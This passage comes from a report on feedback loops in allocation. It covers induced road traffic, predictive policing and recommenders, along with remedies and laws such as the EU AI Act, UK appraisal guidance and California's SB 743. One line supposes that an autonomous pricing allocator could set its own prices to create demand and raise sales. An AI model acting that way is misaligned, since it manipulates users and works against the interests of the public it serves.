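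Forecasters can also remove some feedback by predicting the outcome of each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. If a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing that prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, neither forecast can come true. But a forecaster can correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it. Road planners do the same when they forecast traffic both with and without a new road. This method requires evidence about the option not taken, and it fails if the forecast also affects people directly, such as by frightening them into staying home.

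### Slower updates, prices and caps

Slowing a loop is different from changing how people respond. One example is the hypothetical road whose planner keeps matching capacity to use. Use is again 1.2 × K^e, where capacity K starts at 1 and elasticity e at 0.8.

| Change | Capacity after 10 rounds | Final capacity | Final use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Build only a quarter of the shortfall each round | 1.46 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
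| Charge a price that lowers elasticity to 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Cap capacity at 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.61 |

Charging a price lowers the road's final capacity to 1.44, while building slowly still lets it reach 2.49. The two seem to work equally well after ten rounds because capacity under the slow plan is still growing. With an elasticity of 1, building slowly would only reduce growth from 20% a round to 5%, and the road would still never be big enough.

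Slower updating gives the planner time to measure how people respond before building something that is hard to undo. It can also steady a system that overshoots. Fybish and Susnjak describe retraining methods that, for this reason, prevent large jumps from one model to the next. But shortages last longer. After ten rounds of slow building, use still exceeds capacity by 11%, compared with 2% under the original plan.

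A price can have a large effect without changing elasticity. Suppose a charge reduces use by 10% at every level of capacity and leaves elasticity at 0.8. Capacity then settles at 1.08⁵, or about 1.47, which is 41% lower than without the charge. With fewer drivers, the planner builds less, and building less attracts fewer drivers. A charge that reduced use by a sixth would remove the original shortage, so the planner would have no reason to build.

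These figures come from arithmetic rather than data on real charges. The lower elasticity in European cities with more toll roads suggests that prices can weaken the response to new roads, but few of those tolls were designed to reduce congestion. Prices also exclude people who can't afford to pay, including some who need the road most. An autonomous allocator that sets its own prices to increase sales may use them to create demand.

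A cap limits supply with more certainty, but people still want to use the road. In the example, use stays 12% above capacity, and drivers queue instead of paying. A planner who set the cap too low would also turn away trips worth far more than they cost to serve.

Prices and slower updates don't correct a misleading crime record. Residents don't pay for each patrol, and a program that moves officers more slowly will still have data only on the crimes they discover. A cap on any one area's share of patrols would limit their concentration there, but it would also limit patrols if that area really did have much more crime.

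### Loops worth keeping

Created demand can be worth serving, as it often is on public transport. More passengers can pay for more frequent buses, which shorten everyone's wait. An operator that suppressed this loop would lose the passengers who make good service affordable. It makes sense to let such a loop run as long as the benefit to new users exceeds the cost of serving them plus any harm to others.

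The comparison is harder when the allocator has changed what people want. A viewer who has come to love wrestling may be glad that a site promoted it, though they might have objected a year earlier. Viewing time can't show which judgement should count.

The aim in preventive care is to keep providing it without letting its success hide people's need for it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk of illness is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Repeated retraining might settle on a score of 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the true risk at 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient receives too little treatment. A hold-out set would let the hospital keep estimating the 50% risk and treat the patient accordingly.

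Fybish and Susnjak report a disagreement over whether designers should welcome such effects as potentially good or counteract them. Khosrowi finds both approaches unsatisfactory, because welcoming the effects can let designers' values damage a model's credibility, while counteracting them can sacrifice real benefits.

Technical staff can calculate what would be lost with each choice, but that doesn't qualify them to choose for everyone. Wilder and Welle's method sensibly leaves the choice to policymakers. It gives them a range of lotteries, each of which achieves as much learning as possible for a given level of help to the neediest. A company that profits from created demand has a conflict of interest, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether that demand is worth serving.

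*Exploration on Demand* (2025) proposes letting users control how much a recommender explores. In its tests, language models stood in for real users, who may choose differently. The models compared lists of five recommendations. They picked the exploratory list in 72.7% of cases when the recommender had data on 50 of a user's past choices, but picked the ordinary list slightly more often when it had data on only 10.

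User control also leaves out people who are harmed by a service they don't use. Someone who lives beside a widened road may never drive on it, and residents of a heavily patrolled street have no setting that would reduce the patrols. Public bodies need to consult these people before deciding how much demand to serve.

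## Laws and planning rules on feedback from allocation

No law covers every kind of allocator, but some governments require road planners to allow for induced traffic, and the European Union has a rule on feedback loops in AI systems. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for other purposes, such as preventing discrimination or cutting pollution.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Channel it could affect |
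|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: limit feedback loops | Developers of high-risk AI systems that keep learning | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | All three, if outputs are biased |
| EU AI Act: no predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Developers and police | In force | Records about individuals |
| EU Digital Services Act: assess risks, offer a feed without profiling | The largest platforms and search engines | In force | Mainly preferences and behaviour |
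| UK transport guidance: model how demand responds | Promoters of schemes that need government approval | In force | Behaviour |
| California: judge projects by vehicle miles travelled | Public agencies that review projects | In force | Behaviour |
| City bans on predictive policing | Police in a few American cities | Adopted from 2020 | Records |

### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must prevent possibly biased outputs from affecting the data the system later receives, or keep that risk to a minimum. They must also take measures against any feedback loop that remains.

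This wording applies however the output affects later input. A bank's biased risk score, for example, would count whether it made default more likely by raising an applicant's interest rate or left the bank with no repayment data on people it rejected. The rule may not apply if a system creates demand without being biased in the usual sense, as when a well-planned bus service attracts new passengers.

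Limiting the rule to systems that continue to learn could also exclude some feedback loops. A hot-spot map with a fixed formula does not learn, but patrols guided by the map still produce some of the crime records it displays the next month.

The rule doesn't require developers to estimate how much demand their system creates. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it later receives. A developer might therefore test whether the system still performs well when the data change. That test would miss a loop that keeps predictions accurate, like the one in the coin example.

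None of this applies yet. The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The underlying duties on high-risk systems are unchanged, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

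Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that started using a credit model in November 2027 might therefore never have to follow the rule, unless routine retraining counted as a significant change.

Developers also lack an agreed technical standard for meeting the requirement. The October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard for developers of AI systems, on quality management. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, names a standard on accuracy and robustness that is still in development.

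### Which allocators are high-risk

The EU AI Act has a closed list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of uses the list covers. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission published the draft in May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

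| What the system does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Decides who is eligible for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Ranks emergency calls or dispatches police to them | Yes |
| Recommends where to send crews to contain a wildfire | Yes |
| Predicts where and when burglaries are likely | No |
| Schedules police patrol shifts | No |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
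| Analyses traffic flow without controlling anything | No |
| Forecasts energy demand for an electricity grid | No |

Adding a human decision-maker doesn't by itself take a system off the list, because systems are classified by their purpose. This makes sense for feedback, since British officials created a loop in road building without any automation.

Place-based crime prediction, the best-known example of a feedback loop in AI, is outside the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that the policing entries cover assessments of particular people, while a map of likely burglaries is an assessment of places. The Commission also excludes neighbourhood crime scores, unless they involve profiling individuals. As long as that interpretation stands, the duty to limit feedback loops would not apply to a program like PredPol.

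Such a program might fall under the rules again if a vendor combined it with other tools. The draft treats several AI components as one system when their combined outputs materially influence an individual decision. If a police department bought one product that used crime forecasts to help rank emergency calls, the whole product could be high-risk. A forecast that only guided routine patrols would probably still be exempt.

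Infrastructure software is on the list only if it has a safety function. The European Commission includes traffic-light control because a failure could cause accidents or block ambulances. The 2026 amendment confirms that software intended solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient doesn't have a safety function. A program that recommended which roads to widen would therefore probably not qualify, however much traffic its recommendations created. Ordinary video recommenders and retail pricing agents are not on the list.

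### The ban on predicting individual crime

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that people should be judged on what they do, not on what a program predicts. The guidelines also warn that predictions based on past crimes "may perpetuate or even reinforce biases". The Act's ban could prevent a loop in which police stop a man because of his profile, record more about him, and then give him a higher score, but it doesn't prevent the same loop for a neighbourhood.

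The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the ban does not cover location-based prediction without individual profiling. It also concludes that systems outside the ban will be classed as high-risk. Under the Commission's later draft, however, crime maps are neither banned nor high-risk.

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that none had announced any action under it. This could mean that police and vendors are complying or that nobody is checking.

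### What the Digital Services Act could reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied since 2023 to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and include Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. They must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and users' wellbeing, and the assessment must consider how the recommender contributes to them. Platforms must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit.

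A platform could do all this without finding out whether it had changed users' tastes. The law doesn't require a counterfactual baseline, and a new taste for cooking videos isn't a systemic risk. A loop that kept people awake would be more relevant because it could affect their health. The Chinese platform in Luo and colleagues' study discovered such an effect only because it had randomly assigned users to receive bedtime reminders. A European platform without such an experiment could honestly report that it had no evidence of the problem.

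Regulators can ask platforms how they test their recommenders, and approved researchers can request data. Old logs from a single recommender wouldn't be enough to distinguish tastes users already had from tastes it created, but records of past experiments might be. Access has been a problem in practice. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers access to public data.

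The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Users who choose it can avoid recommendations based on their own past clicks, but the platform may still rank posts by overall popularity. That can create a different feedback loop, in which popular posts get more exposure and become more popular.

The people who choose this option are also a poor comparison group, since they may differ from other users in ways that affect what they watch. Researchers would need to assign the two feeds at random, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. Even then, switching off the algorithm for existing users might not reveal its influence, as was probably the case on X.

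The option also has to be easy to keep using. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam found that Facebook and Instagram made this too hard, partly because the apps returned users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choices, and Meta said it would appeal.

### Road appraisal in Britain

Goodwin quotes a 1968 British government manual which reported that large road schemes had often generated between 5% and 25% more traffic than the normal forecast. The ministry abandoned its rule-of-thumb allowances for this induced traffic in the late 1970s, and SACTRA's 1994 report led to their return.

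In its guidance, the Department for Transport now generally expects promoters who need its approval to use variable demand modelling. This accounts for changes in how often people travel, where they go and which mode they use when a scheme alters the time or cost of a journey, whereas a fixed demand model accounts only for drivers changing routes. Modellers run the model with and without the scheme, so the method includes an estimate of the demand the scheme creates. The run without the scheme must also allow for people travelling less as congestion gets worse.

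The guidance allows appraisals of some small schemes to assume fixed demand, on the grounds that their effects are too small to matter. It has long treated schemes costing less than £5 million as generally modest. Goodwin objects that this causes problems of scale and consistency and could bias decisions. For example, suppose a county improves 40 junctions and each improvement adds 0.1% to the county's traffic. Each appraisal would record no induced traffic, but together the schemes would add about 4%.

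Freight is the other main exception, because the guidance normally treats the number of lorry and van journeys as fixed. Goodwin wants a new freight model in the long run and approximate corrections in the meantime. He reports that the officials and other experts who commented on his drafts had no particular objection in principle, though this doesn't in itself change the guidance.

Objectors now have more room to dispute a forecast than they did after the House of Lords ruling of 1980. That ruling no longer applies, because the department requires appraisals to consider uncertainty in forecasts. But Goodwin says the models are not always available or documented well enough for outsiders to test them.

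### California's change of measure

California has changed how its environmental reviews judge a project's effect on traffic. The main measure used to be how much the project would delay drivers. A block of flats in a city centre could fail this test because its residents would slow traffic at nearby junctions, and the usual remedy was to widen the road. A new motorway lane passed easily because it was expected to reduce delay.

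California's SB 743, passed in 2013, led to a new test for the environmental harm caused by a project's traffic, which has applied statewide since July 2020. Agencies now generally look at how many vehicle miles a project adds, and delay to drivers no longer counts as environmental harm in itself. Flats near shops and a railway station tend to do well under this test, while a new motorway lane can do badly because it induces traffic.

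Caltrans uses elasticities to estimate how much driving new lanes add. Suppose a county has 1,000 lane miles of interstate, which carry 15 million vehicle miles a day. Adding 20 lane miles increases capacity by 2%. With an elasticity of 1, the extra driving is 2% of 15 million, or 300,000 vehicle miles a day. Because the elasticity is an average, the estimate may be inaccurate for a particular city, as congested and uncongested cities can respond very differently.

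The state's rule also has gaps. For road projects, local agencies may choose another suitable measure instead of vehicle miles, which Caltrans uses for state highways. State guidance applies the test to cars and light trucks, and allows but does not require agencies to include heavy lorries. This resembles the British exception for freight.

The law allows roads that increase driving but requires agencies to disclose the increase. An agency that finds significant harm must adopt feasible ways to reduce it. It can still approve the project if it explains why the benefits outweigh the remaining harm.

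### Predictive policing in the United States and Britain

The United States has no national ban on predictive policing. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, became the first American city to ban the practice, and Oakland followed in 2021. The Santa Cruz council can still approve a system if it finds, from peer-reviewed research, that the technology protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias.

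A ban stops a program from directing patrols, but officers may still use the same incomplete records to choose where to go.

Other cities require disclosure. A 2020 New York law requires the police to publish a policy on the use and impact of each surveillance technology, and an inspector general audits compliance. In the first audit, in 2022, the inspector general criticised the department for covering several technologies with one policy and for using general wording. Even a detailed policy would not show whether patrols were affecting forecasts unless the police also published data on where officers had been.

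Speakers at the National Academies workshop proposed rules that would address the loop more directly. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, argued that an unbiased program would leave out public disorder offences and crimes discovered by police. He also suggested that police forces receiving federal grants could be required to plan for evaluation and audits. Renée Cummings said the risk depends on the response to a prediction. If a city responds to a predicted hot spot with better street lighting instead of patrols, it sends no extra officers there to discover offences.

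Britain has not banned place-based crime prediction either. In early 2025, Amnesty International UK reported that 32 British police forces had used it. Later that year, the government announced funding for a detailed crime map of England and Wales, which it wants in use by 2030.

The closest British equivalent to a rule on biased feedback loops is the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect groups such as ethnic minorities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The same reasoning could require a force to check a patrol program for bias. But the duty would help little if the program over-policed one district at the expense of another with a similar demographic makeup.

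### Estimating the effect in advance or monitoring it later

British and Californian road rules require an estimate of the traffic a new road will create before the project is approved. The case for this is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse, and a motorway is unlikely to be demolished because it filled up. The estimate also lets the public compare the project with a smaller road or a railway while those are still possible.

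The weakness is that the promoter usually produces the estimate and benefits if it is favourable. Goodwin has heard two explanations for the ministry's decision in the 1970s to stop counting induced traffic: that it simplified modelling, and that it made a more persuasive case for roads officials thought essential.

The effect of a new recommender is also much harder to estimate than that of a new road, because road planners have decades of measured elasticities and nobody has comparable figures for how strongly people respond to different recommenders. Several speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted an independent body to evaluate police technology before departments use it, and some compared this to how the United States approves medicines. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, suggested weighing such requirements against urgent threats to public safety.

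Monitoring uses evidence of what people did, so it can catch effects that no model predicted, which is partly why the AI Act relies on it. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, an explanatory passage of the Act, presents monitoring after release as a way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. But this monitoring does not cover sensitive operational data held by police. If those data include patrol logs, a vendor would lack the information needed to correct crime records for where officers had been.

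Monitoring has been poor so far. National Highways long used a method that tended to hide induced traffic, and only two of the 43 American agencies that The Markup and Gizmodo approached supplied records of how officers had responded to PredPol. In both the road and policing cases, the authorities had not collected or used data in a way that could show the allocator's effect.

Regulators have to plan monitoring before they approve an automated allocator. For example, a regulator could let a police department use a patrol program in a random half of its districts for a year if the department logged every visit and surveyed residents in both halves. The department could then compare the two halves to measure the program's effect before expanding it. Once the program covered every district, that comparison would no longer be possible.

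Randomised trials are rarely practical for motorways, but an agency can choose comparison roads and start counting traffic on them before construction begins. Recommenders are easier to test in stages and can be withdrawn quickly, though their effects on users may continue after withdrawal.
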